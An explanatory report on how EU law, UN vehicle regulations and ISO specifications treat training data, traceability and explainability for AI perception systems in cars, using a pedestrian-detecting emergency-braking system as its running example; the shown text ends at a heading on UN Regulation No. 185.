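# EU and ISO requirements on AI data, traceability and explainability, and how they apply to vehicle perception systems

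## What is a vehicle perception system, and what rules govern its data?

A vehicle perception system turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, such as the position of a pedestrian or the edge of a lane. The sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In most modern systems, a trained model produces the description. Engineers fit the model to a large number of examples instead of writing code that defines what a pedestrian looks like, so the model can miss kinds of pedestrians that the examples leave out.

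Lawmakers and standards bodies have therefore begun to set requirements for the data, the records kept about it, and explanations of the model's output. Failing to meet some of these requirements can keep a car off the market, but carmakers can legally ignore others.

### The running example: a pedestrian detector

A car's perception system might use a camera behind the windscreen that sends images to a model many times a second. For each image, the model returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Other software tracks the boxes from one image to the next and estimates whether the car and the person will collide. If it predicts a collision and the driver does not react, the car brakes.

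Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU have needed emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, requires this function but lets manufacturers choose the sensors and software. A camera with a trained model is one way to comply.

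Carmakers rarely publish the insides of such a system, but researchers have built an open one. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. Its detector belongs to the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"). The model divides each image into a grid, and each cell of the grid proposes boxes with confidence scores and a class. Many of the proposals cover the same person, so the software compares them by intersection over union:

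IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one box covers)

The overlap score ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. When boxes overlap heavily, the software keeps one and drops the rest. SMIRK also checks for images that differ too much from its training data, because a model produces an output even for those.

### From recorded drive to retrained model

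Work on the data starts before any driving, with the definition of the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a driving function should work. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2025) treats this domain as the model's input space and maps each part of it to a requirement on the dataset. For example, if the detector should work on wet city streets at night, the dataset needs images recorded in those conditions. One of the paper's sample requirements is a real-world test set of at least 2,200 frames (single images from a recording). This is easy to check, but it doesn't specify what the frames show.

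Test cars then record data on routes planned to cover the required conditions in as few kilometres as possible. Each recording carries metadata such as weather, location and sensor calibration. If a scene is too rare or dangerous to record, engineers can generate it in a simulator or alter existing images. However, Borg and colleagues, who trained SMIRK on simulated images, found that simulation especially limited the validity of their negative examples.

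Then engineers choose which frames to keep. They look for frames that meet a requirement, frames likely to improve the model where it is weak, and outliers. This choice matters as much as the driving, because a scene they discard contributes nothing to the model.

Annotation means adding labels to the sensor data, such as a box around each pedestrian. Labeling by hand is expensive, so companies use other models to propose labels. Those models make mistakes too, and Abbaspour and colleagues point out that human review is slow because the mistakes are unpredictable. They propose adding another layer of automated checks.

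Annotators also need to know what counts as a pedestrian, including whether a person in a wheelchair does. EU law only partly answers this. A recital of the General Safety Regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, limits the technical requirements to pedestrians and cyclists because only these existed as harmonised test targets. The European Union intended later changes to cover people in wheelchairs and on scooters and self-balancing vehicles. Annotation teams cannot wait for those changes because they already have to label wheelchair users in their data.

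Engineers then split the labelled frames into separate sets. They fit the model to the training data, tune it on the validation data, and evaluate the finished model on the test data. The terms vary between sources. For example, "development data" means the training set in SMIRK's documents but the validation set in the Qualcomm paper.

The training, validation and test sets have to be independent, whatever they are called. If one frame of a video is used for training and the next for testing, the model is tested on almost the same image it was trained on, and its score overstates its performance. This is called leakage, and it is not always so obvious. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two well-known driving datasets whose training, validation and test sets often contain recordings of the same places. When researchers separated the sets by geography, the measured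 performance of mapping models fell significantly.

A car may brake too late even if its perception model scores well on images. Tests of the model alone miss many safety violations, so Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK all the way through to braking.

After release, engineers repeatedly identify wrong predictions from cars in use, send the images back for new labels, retrain the model and deploy it again. Both the dataset and the model change each time, so a question about a detector's training data has a definite answer only for a specific version.

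### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Suppose the detector reacts late to a child in a dark coat at dusk, and an investigator wants to know why.

*Data governance* is the set of rules, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to choose, collect, prepare, check and retire data. For a vehicle perception system, this includes who decided how many dusk images were enough, and why.

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and how it has been changed since. For an image taken at dusk, it would include the drive and camera it came from, the person or program that drew the box, and any later brightening.

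*Traceability* is the ability to follow recorded links from a system's behaviour back to its software, model, data and requirements, and forward again. The investigator starts from the software version in the car and works back to the model, the dataset it was trained on and the requirement that called for dusk images. If a batch of those images has bad labels, the investigator can follow the same links forward to every other model trained on the batch. Provenance is the part of this chain that covers the data.

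*Transparency* means providing information about a system, including its limits and data, whether or not anyone can explain its individual outputs. One example is a warning in the owner's manual about the system's limits in poor light.

*Explainability* is the ability to state what factors led a system to an output, in a form a given person can use. The investigator would need to learn why the system gave this child a low score in this image.

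A company can achieve much of governance, provenance, traceability and transparency through disciplined record-keeping, but explainability also depends on the model. A detector computes its score from a very large number of numerical weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to anything like "dark coat". A fully documented dataset can therefore produce a model whose individual decisions nobody can account for. For example, SMIRK's makers released the software with a complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The process they followed produces 34 items of evidence, yet Borg and colleagues write that the models "do not actively explain their outputs".

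A tool might highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the score and show that the model relied on the background. Without records of the training images, the investigator would still not know why the model learned to do this.

### Type-approval

A carmaker needs type-approval before it can sell a vehicle in the EU. Type-approval is an authority's official confirmation that a vehicle type meets the technical rules, so one approval can cover a very large number of cars.

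UN Regulation No. 152 contains the technical rules for the running example. The EU's Official Journal publishes them in Spanish as the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reprints them in English. The manufacturer's application includes a description of the vehicle type and documents that give access to the basic design of the braking system. The manufacturer also gives a representative vehicle to a technical service, the organisation that runs the tests.

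The pedestrian test uses a soft, jointed dummy of a child as the target. The UNECE text sets performance limits for a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses a dry, straight road at a right angle, at no more than 5 km/h, in daylight of at least 2,000 lux. A passenger car travelling at up to 40 km/h must avoid the impact. At 60 km/h, it may hit the pedestrian at up to 35 km/h. These limits do not cover heavy rain, fog or dazzling sun, or cases where a second person is crossing or a cluster of objects is beside the pedestrian.

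The listed conditions are a small part of what a driver meets in a year, and the regulation's introduction states that it "cannot cover all the traffic conditions". Outside the listed conditions, the system must still not switch itself off or change its control strategy without good reason, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this. A separate test for darkness may soon be added. According to notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks UN vehicle rules, the responsible working group met in Tokyo in November 2026 and made night-time pedestrian tests a priority. The group plans for new rules to enter into force in September 2028, with a transition of two to three years.

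Carmakers can't sell new cars or vans in the European Union that fail to comply with its regulation. Since 7 July 2024, national authorities have had to refuse approval to new vehicle types without a compliant system that brakes for pedestrians and cyclists. Since 7 July 2026, they have also had to refuse registration to any new car or van without one.

### Which documents bind, and how

| Document | Who writes it | If a carmaker ignores it |
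|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | European Parliament and Council | It breaks the law; under vehicle rules, authorities refuse approval or registration |
| Delegated act | European Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or Council | Same as for an EU regulation |
| Implementing act | European Commission, with a committee of member states | Same as for an EU regulation |
| UN vehicle regulation | Governments that have joined a 1958 UN agreement | Authorities refuse approval where EU law makes the regulation compulsory |
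| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No penalty, but it must prove compliance another way |
| ISO or ISO/IEC standard | International committees of experts | No legal penalty, unless a law or contract incorporates the standard |
| ISO publicly available specification | An ISO committee, by a quicker route | Same as for an ISO standard |

An EU regulation takes effect without national legislation because it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable", as the General Safety Regulation states at its end. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is also a regulation, but it applies to cars mostly through the vehicle approval rules.

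Parliament and the Council leave technical detail to the Commission, which sets it through delegated acts and implementing acts. A delegated act can supplement a regulation or amend parts of it. Under the General Safety Regulation, Parliament or the Council has two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by two months. An implementing act lays down uniform procedures and specifications. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft, and for vehicle safety the Commission may not adopt it if the committee delivers no opinion. The approval rules for fully automated vehicles are an implementing act.

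UN vehicle regulations take effect less directly. Countries vote to adopt them at a UNECE forum in Geneva. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), 39 of the 56 parties that apply No. 152 were present when the forum adopted the version with a bicycle test. No. 152 is an "if-fitted" regulation, which means it sets out how emergency braking must perform but leaves each country to decide whether cars must have it. The EU requires it and accepts approval under No. 152 as EU approval. When the UN text changes, the Commission updates the EU's list of compulsory UN regulations by delegated act. A European Commission draft lists the amended version of No. 152 among the reasons for such an update.

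A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Following it is voluntary, but the Commission explains that once the standard is referenced in the Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The Commission checks the standard against the law before adding the reference, so a standard that its standards body has published does not give this presumption until then.

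Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), including those it issues jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), carry no such presumption in themselves. European bodies can adopt an ISO text as a European standard, but ISO texts sometimes fit EU law poorly. The Commission requested a new quality management standard for the AI Act because the goals and definitions in the existing ISO/IEC 42001 did not match those in the Act.

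An ISO standard can also become compulsory when a regulation cites it. UN Regulation No. 152 requires the child dummy to conform to ISO 19206-2, so that specification is mandatory for anyone seeking approval under the regulation.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the important publicly available specification (PAS) for perception data. ISO issues a PAS before there is the broad agreement a full standard needs, usually because an industry wants guidance soon. Carmakers have no general legal duty to follow ISO/PAS 8800, but a customer may require it in a supply contract, and an assessor may ask why a company didn't use it.

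### Driver assistance and automated driving

Emergency braking is driver assistance. A human drives the whole time and can override the system by steering or pressing hard on the accelerator. An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions, without a human driver's supervision. The European Union's regulation distinguishes an "automated vehicle", which drives itself for certain periods but may need the driver to intervene, from a "fully automated vehicle", which needs no supervision.

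The same pedestrian detector could serve in an assisted or a fully automated vehicle, but its errors would have different consequences. If emergency braking misses a pedestrian in an assisted car, an attentive driver may still stop. A fully automated vehicle has no driver to step in, and the limits of its operational design domain matter much more. False alarms are also a problem in an assisted car, because a driver whose car brakes for shadows may turn the system off. UN Regulation No. 152 requires manufacturers to guard against false alarms.

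Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation provides for additional specifications for automated and fully automated vehicles. Some of these concern AI systems that are safety components, meaning parts that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. When the Commission writes those specifications, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of prohibition. Article 7, which makes emergency braking compulsory, does not require this of the Commission.

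## Does the EU AI Act apply to a car's perception system?

Very little of the EU AI Act applies directly to a car's pedestrian detector. From August 2028 the Act will most likely classify the detector as high-risk, but it exempts vehicle systems from nearly all the duties of that classification. It leaves the Commission to add similar requirements to vehicle approval law, and sets no date for doing so.

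The answer depends on the Act's definition of a safety component, the classification rule in Article 6(1), the list of product laws in Annex I and the scope rule in Article 2(2). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed or added to all four and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the full text.

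### Is the detector a safety component?

Under Article 3(14), a part is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. The 2026 amendment kept both tests and added that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name, determines that purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the evidence of the intended purpose is in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

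A detector that triggers emergency braking qualifies easily. The General Safety Regulation defines emergency braking by its purpose of avoiding or mitigating a collision, and the detector is the part that detects the pedestrian. The closest example in the Commission's draft is a factory camera system that detects a person in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop.

The failure test matters more for functions that carmakers sell as comfort. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation or convenience, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. That could include lane assistance, even if a carmaker describes it as a convenience. The European Commission had already used lane assistance as an example in May 2026, before the new paragraphs existed, reasoning that a system meant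 only to make driving more pleasant can still steer unexpectedly and cause a crash. The Commission also counts false negatives, false positives and late outputs as failures, which would include missing a pedestrian, detecting one who isn't there, or detecting one too late.

Many cars use one perception model for several functions. The exclusion would not cover a model that feeds both a parking display and emergency braking, because the display is not its sole use.

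### Is it high-risk?

Under Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which someone other than the manufacturer checks it before sale.

The detector meets the first condition because Annex I lists both main vehicle laws: Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which sets out the type-approval system, and the General Safety Regulation.

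The second condition, third-party assessment, takes more interpretation. The term comes from a different branch of EU product law, in which "notified bodies" (testing organisations that governments designate) assess products such as lifts. In its draft, the Commission explains the condition through that branch's procedures and never discusses type-approval. But type-approval certainly looks like a third-party assessment, since it involves a public authority and a technical service. The Commission also accepts "equivalent mechanisms" and treats close scrutiny before sale as the deciding factor.

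The Act's structure gives a better reason to count type-approval as a third-party assessment. Article 2(2) has a special rule for vehicle-related systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), and that rule would not apply to anything in an ordinary car if type-approval did not count. Another new paragraph, Article 6(1c), excludes assessments required solely for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference, but this does not exclude the approval of a car's brakes, which is plainly about safety.

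The classification is therefore very likely but open to challenge. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which cover the general principles, leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, after missing the original deadline of 2 February 2026 reported in IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

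### What Article 2(2) removes

Annex I has two sections. Section A lists laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Providers of high-risk AI for those products must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B lists laws on vehicle approval, aviation, railways, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery.

Under the amended Article 2(2), "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112" apply to high-risk systems related to Section B products, according to the Future of Life Institute's reprint. The pedestrian detector is therefore exempt from the data requirements in Article 10, the duties to write technical documentation and run a quality management system, and the Act's fines.

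The articles that still apply impose almost no obligations on a carmaker. Article 6(1) provides the classification. Articles 102 to 109 amend other EU laws, including the vehicle laws, and Article 110 amends a directive on collective lawsuits by consumers. Article 111 contains transitional rules, and Article 112 covers reviews of the Act. Article 60a, on road testing, is the only one that a carmaker might use in its daily work.

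Articles 57 to 59 provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. They apply to vehicle systems only to the extent that vehicle law has integrated the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

The exemption also covers suppliers, because it applies to AI systems "related to" Section B products, whoever makes them. A camera company that sells a finished detector to a carmaker is treated the same as a carmaker that builds its own. But if the company adapts the detector to watch for people in lift doors, that version may have to meet the full requirements, because lifts are in Section A.

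The exemption also has a disadvantage for carmakers. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Because this duty does not apply to vehicle systems, a carmaker that wants a supplier's annotation records has to negotiate for them.

### What "taken into account" can compel

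Articles 107 and 109 give instructions to the Commission instead of imposing direct duties. Both concern AI systems that are safety components and refer to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). These include requirements on risk management, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 107 adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/858 on delegated acts that concern such systems and amend Annex II, the table of technical rules a vehicle must meet for approval. When the Commission adopts these acts, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account", according to *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, an annotated copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 109 adds a matching clause to Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation for implementing acts on automated and fully automated vehicles.

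The phrase obliges the Commission to consider the requirements when it drafts one of these acts, and a court could in principle annul an act if the Commission ignored them altogether. But the Commission doesn't have to copy them. It may adapt the data rules to vehicles or conclude that existing tests are sufficient. Under Recital 49, it should respect the technical features of each sector and not interfere with the sector's existing approval procedures and authorities.

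The phrase also does not require the Commission to adopt an act, because the duty applies only "when adopting" one. Carmakers and approval authorities have no duty under either article until a requirement appears in an approval act.

Even this indirect route is narrow for emergency braking. Article 109 does not cover the braking rules, which are in Article 7. Article 4(3), which gives the power to update the list of compulsory UN regulations, also has no AI clause in the European Union's consolidated text of August 2026. Article 107 could in theory cover a braking system, but the table it concerns only refers to other acts, so another act would first have to contain the data requirements.

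Parliament and the Council fixed a similar gap in aviation in July 2026. The original Act had added the "taken into account" clause to only some of the relevant articles of the EU's aviation safety law. The amending regulation added it to seven more, and its recitals describe this as a technical correction to make sure the requirements are "fully covered". The regulation made no such correction for vehicles, and its recitals do not explain why.

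### The dates

Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission already has the duty set out in Articles 107 and 109. The classification rule in Article 6(1) and the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2028 for systems related to Annex I products. This difference in dates causes no legal problem, because Articles 107 and 109 depend on the definition of a safety component, which has applied since February 2025, and not on whether a system is classified as high-risk.

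The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Annex II to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2026) adds automated valet parking and driver control assistance to the approval table. Both functions depend on perception, but the explanatory memorandum and recitals never mention the AI Act. The Commission adopted the regulation on 23 March 2026 using the power that Article 107 concerns, four months before the duty in that article began to apply. The omission therefore broke no rule, and it is weak evidence of what the Commission will do now that the duty exists.

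### Machinery has a deadline

Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A, and the high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to makers of AI safety components for machines. The amendment moved machinery to Section B, which also contains vehicles, but gave the Commission a much firmer instruction for machinery than for vehicles.

| | Machinery | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Take the AI requirements into account if it adopts certain approval acts |
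| AI Act provisions concerned | Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Articles 8 to 15 |
| Required result | The new rules reflect the relevant requirements and give protection consistent with the AI Act | None stated |
| Deadline | The new rules apply by 2 August 2028 | None |

The extra articles for machinery are important for tracing failures because they cover quality management, keeping the logs that a system generates, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Neither Article 107 nor Article 109 requires the Commission to consider these articles for cars.

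According to the recitals, the machinery deadline is meant to avoid a legal gap. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a system that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform to the new machinery rules on high-risk AI.

For vehicles, the amending regulation contains only an expectation, in recital 27, that the Section B laws will incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it does not create a duty by itself. The Commission has no deadline for vehicles, whereas a member state or the Parliament could take it to court for failing to act if it missed the machinery deadline.

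By 7 July 2027, the nearest fixed date in vehicle law, the Commission must report on how well the systems required by the General Safety Regulation work, and it may propose changes to the law. The report does not have to cover AI or training data.

The difference is hard to justify by risk alone, because a camera that stops a factory robot when a worker steps too close does much the same job as one that stops a car for a child. By August 2028, the rules for the robot's camera must reflect the AI Act's data requirements, while the rules for the car's camera may still contain no such requirements.

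### Must carmakers meet the high-risk duties from 2028?

The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to systems such as the pedestrian detector, although the trade press often claims that carmakers must comply with them directly from 2 August 2028. The mistake is understandable. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm alert, tells clients that systems "subject to product regulation must comply by August 2, 2028". European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028.

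These are fair summaries for a general reader, and a maker of medical devices can rely on them, but a carmaker has to check which section of Annex I covers its product. The distinction is easy to miss because Article 113 gives a single date for high-risk systems under "Article 6(1) and Annex I" without separating the two sections. That date only determines when the duties begin for companies that have them. Article 2(2) determines which companies have them, and it excludes Articles 8 to 15 for vehicles without any time limit.

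The European Commission reads the text the same way. Its draft guidelines apply the high-risk requirements to Section A products, but only a few articles to Section B products. The draft's list of articles predates the amendment and so omits Article 60a, but this doesn't change the conclusion for carmakers. The pedestrian detector will be classified as high-risk from 2 August 2028, but the classification will give its maker no new duties under the AI Act.

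The claim could still become true in substance if the Commission wrote equivalent requirements into the approval rules. Carmakers would then have to meet those requirements to get type-approval, from whatever date the rules set.

### Testing on public roads

The new Article 60a lets member states allow companies to test high-risk AI in Section B products in real-world conditions, outside a regulatory sandbox. The stated aim is to check whether the systems meet Articles 8 to 15. Those articles do not apply to cars, but according to Recital 27, vehicle law should eventually contain similar requirements, so companies need a way to test against them in advance.

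A member state that wants to allow such tests must first adopt a framework and notify it to the Commission. The company then agrees a testing plan with the national authority responsible for AI or for the product. Article 60a also carries over many of the conditions in Article 60, which governs real-world tests of other high-risk systems. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by the same length, and suitably qualified people must oversee it. Article 60a leaves out Article 60's requirement that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, presumably because nobody can undo an emergency stop.

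The consent rule is hard to apply to road testing. Test subjects must give informed consent, which is simple for a passenger or a safety driver. But the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and it's unclear whether this includes someone who happens to cross the road in front of the car. This will probably have to be settled in a national framework, because testing a pedestrian detector would be nearly impossible if everyone who crossed had to consent first.

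Article 60a does not replace existing permits for test vehicles. Tests under the article must comply with vehicle approval law, although under paragraph 6 those rules should not prevent Article 60a from applying where this is necessary for the test. It is uncertain how far a member state could use that sentence to relax an approval rule. The article is also optional for member states, so a carmaker may be able to use it in one country but not in another.

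### Other AI in the car

The exemption in Article 2(2) applies to individual AI systems, not to the whole car. It covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so a system in the same car that is not a safety component can fall under the rest of the Act.

The Act's high-risk requirements apply to AI in cars mainly through Annex III, which lists uses that are high-risk whatever product they appear in. The requirements for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, eight months before those for Annex I products. The list includes emotion recognition, remote biometric identification and some kinds of biometric categorisation. If a cabin camera system infers that the driver is angry and changes the music, its provider may have to meet all the high-risk duties. A camera that recognises the owner's face to unlock the car is not covered, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm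 a person's claimed identity. The pedestrian detector is outside the biometric categories as long as it detects people without identifying them.

Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, which could include a fleet camera that scores delivery drivers. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

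Drowsiness warnings, which EU law requires in new cars, do not count as emotion recognition under the Act. A recital excludes the detection of physical states such as fatigue, and gives drivers as an example. A drowsiness warning is also a safety component, so Article 2(2) exempts it from most of the Act.

A system that detects a driver's anger to prevent a crash is harder to classify, because it fits both Article 6(1) and Annex III. The 2026 amendment specifies which assessment procedure applies when a Section A product also falls under Annex III, but not when a Section B product does. The word "only" in Article 2(2) favours the exemption, but a regulator could argue that Annex III protects fundamental rights, which type-approval does not check.

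General-purpose AI models, such as the large language model behind a voice assistant, can perform a wide range of tasks and have their own rules. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the company that puts such a model on the EU market to document it, give information to businesses that build it into their own systems, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The company must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the Commission's AI Office. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from publishing the summary.

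These duties still apply despite Article 2(2), which exempts AI systems, not the models that Article 53 regulates. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model for its cars can therefore expect documentation from the supplier, even if the finished system is a vehicle safety component. If the carmaker develops such a model itself and puts it on the market, it must meet the duties itself.

Article 53 provides little information about the pedestrian detector's training data. A network trained only to find people and vehicles in camera images does not perform a wide enough range of tasks to be a general-purpose model, so nobody has to publish a summary of its training data. If a developer instead starts with a large image-and-text model and trains it further on its own recordings, the model supplier's summary would describe the broad sources of the original data, such as public datasets and websites.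 The summary would not show how many images included children at dusk or who labelled the images, and it would not cover the developer's recordings.

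## What do vehicle approval rules ask about AI?

Vehicle approval rules contain almost nothing about how a manufacturer trains its AI. Authorities examine how the vehicle behaves, how the manufacturer argues that it is safe, and how the manufacturer manages safety. Only one sentence in the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles mentions learning algorithms, and it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary pedestrian detector. New UN rules take a similar approach. A UN working group has drafted a catalogue of AI risks that covers data, but it isn't binding.

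### Approving a fully automated vehicle in the EU

The main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a defined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. EU law still caps registrations for the first two uses at 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to manage safety from design to decommissioning. The authority audits how the manufacturer sets requirements, tests, tracks failures, releases software and collects data from vehicles in use. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must also run independent internal audits, for example every two years.

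The manufacturer then documents the system's design, its operational design domain and the measures that keep it safe. The authority keeps this package for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis, also for ten years, and must make it available for inspection. Assessors use spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the company has put it into practice.

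The hazard analysis must cover cases where the system misunderstands its surroundings, and the regulation lists missed and false detections as examples of hazards that arise without any fault. A manufacturer must therefore address the detector's errors, but no rule sets a minimum detection rate. Overall, the vehicle must not increase risk compared with manual driving. A footnote suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which helps explain why the assessment relies heavily on analysis and simulation.

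The authority or its technical service must also conduct or witness physical tests. The requirements for pedestrians are stricter than those for emergency braking:

| | Emergency braking (UN Regulation No. 152) | Fully automated vehicle (2022 rules) | Automated valet parking (2026 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h | Avoid impact at up to 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, may hit at up to 35 km/h | Avoid impact at up to 60 km/h | Avoid all impacts; top speed 30 km/h |
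| Pedestrian hidden from view at first | No limit | Reduce impact speed by at least 20 km/h | Avoid all impacts |
| Conditions | Dry road, daylight | Whole operational design domain | Whole operational design domain |

For people and vehicles that enter the car's lane, the 2022 rules set a minimum time to collision above which the car must avoid the crash:

minimum time = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the car's speed relative to whoever enters the lane, and β is its braking deceleration, assumed under the rules to be 6 m/s² when passengers wear seat belts. The car has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At 50 km/h the result is 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. The duty applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Because the car has only 0.1 seconds to start braking, in practice the perception system has to detect and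 track the person before they step into the lane.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and position for the tests, which makes it harder to tune a model to one known test. The manufacturer also has to show that the perception system can handle faulty sensor data and bad weather. The authority relies on the manufacturer's evidence for conditions that nobody tests.

### Where an authority could ask about training data

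The regulation's only sentence about learning requires the manufacturer to "document the data processing if continuous learning algorithms are implemented". The regulation doesn't define continuous learning, but the term normally means that a model keeps changing while in use. Most detectors change only when engineers release a retrained version, so the requirement probably doesn't cover them. Even where it applies, it sets no standard for data coverage or annotation quality.

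Another, potentially broader provision requires the manufacturer to identify the design methods and tools for its software and give evidence of how it determined "the realisation of the ADS [automated driving system] logic". In a trained model, much of that logic comes from the training data, so an authority could reasonably ask for dataset records. However, the regulation doesn't require the authority to ask for them and gives no criteria for judging what it receives.

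The manufacturer also has to list every input variable and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. This is simple for a speed sensor, but a camera image contains millions of pixels whose effects depend on each other. A manufacturer will therefore presumably describe the camera as one input and not explain how the model works internally.

The regulation's most detailed data rules apply to simulators. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must document the data it used to validate the simulator, including their quality, and show that the data cover the functions it wants to simulate. It must also be able to trace each result to the simulator version and set-up that produced it. The regulation's term for this is "data pedigree", which resembles provenance. The manufacturer therefore has to account for the data behind the simulated pedestrians in its tests, but not for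 the real images it used to train the detector.

Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262, the standard on faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. They must also be able to relate this work to cybersecurity. The regulation doesn't require knowledge of machine learning, so an assessor could qualify without having examined a training dataset.

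The European Commission adopted these rules two years before the AI Act became law, and they don't refer to it.

### The 2026 rules on valet parking

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* then added the function to the main approval table, so carmakers can now sell unlimited numbers of cars with it.

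Some of the new tests target specific weaknesses in perception. Testers cover a sensor while the car is moving, and the car must react safely. They disconnect a sensor to check whether the system detects the disconnection. They also place hard-to-detect objects at random in the car's path, such as objects with a uniform surface or little contrast with the background. These tests come closer than anything in the 2022 rules to checking the perception system itself, although the authority still judges it by what the car does.

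Other tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place it in eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, so if it chooses a standing child, the test does not show whether the car would stop for a toddler sitting on the ground. The manufacturer still has a general duty to avoid all collisions in the car's path, and the 2022 rules call for special attention to children and prams in car parks. The authority sets the pass criteria and can add conditions, so it could insist on a smaller object.

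The amendment also changed the supplier rule for all fully automated vehicles. The 2022 version required suitable arrangements with suppliers to ensure that the suppliers' safety management met most of the same requirements. The new version covers any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system, and mentions service providers. That seems to include a company that labels images for the detector. Its processes would have to be documented and open to internal audit, but the rule does not mention labels or their accuracy.

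The amendment does not mention AI, training data or the AI Act. The Commission adopted it almost five months before its duty to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" began to apply. According to the recitals, valet parking is only the first use for which the limit on numbers is lifted, so more amendments are likely. The next one that concerns an AI safety component will be the first for which the Commission has to take those requirements into account.

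### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, both on automated driving, at its session of 22–26 June 2026. Its experts developed the two in parallel to keep the technical requirements the same (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

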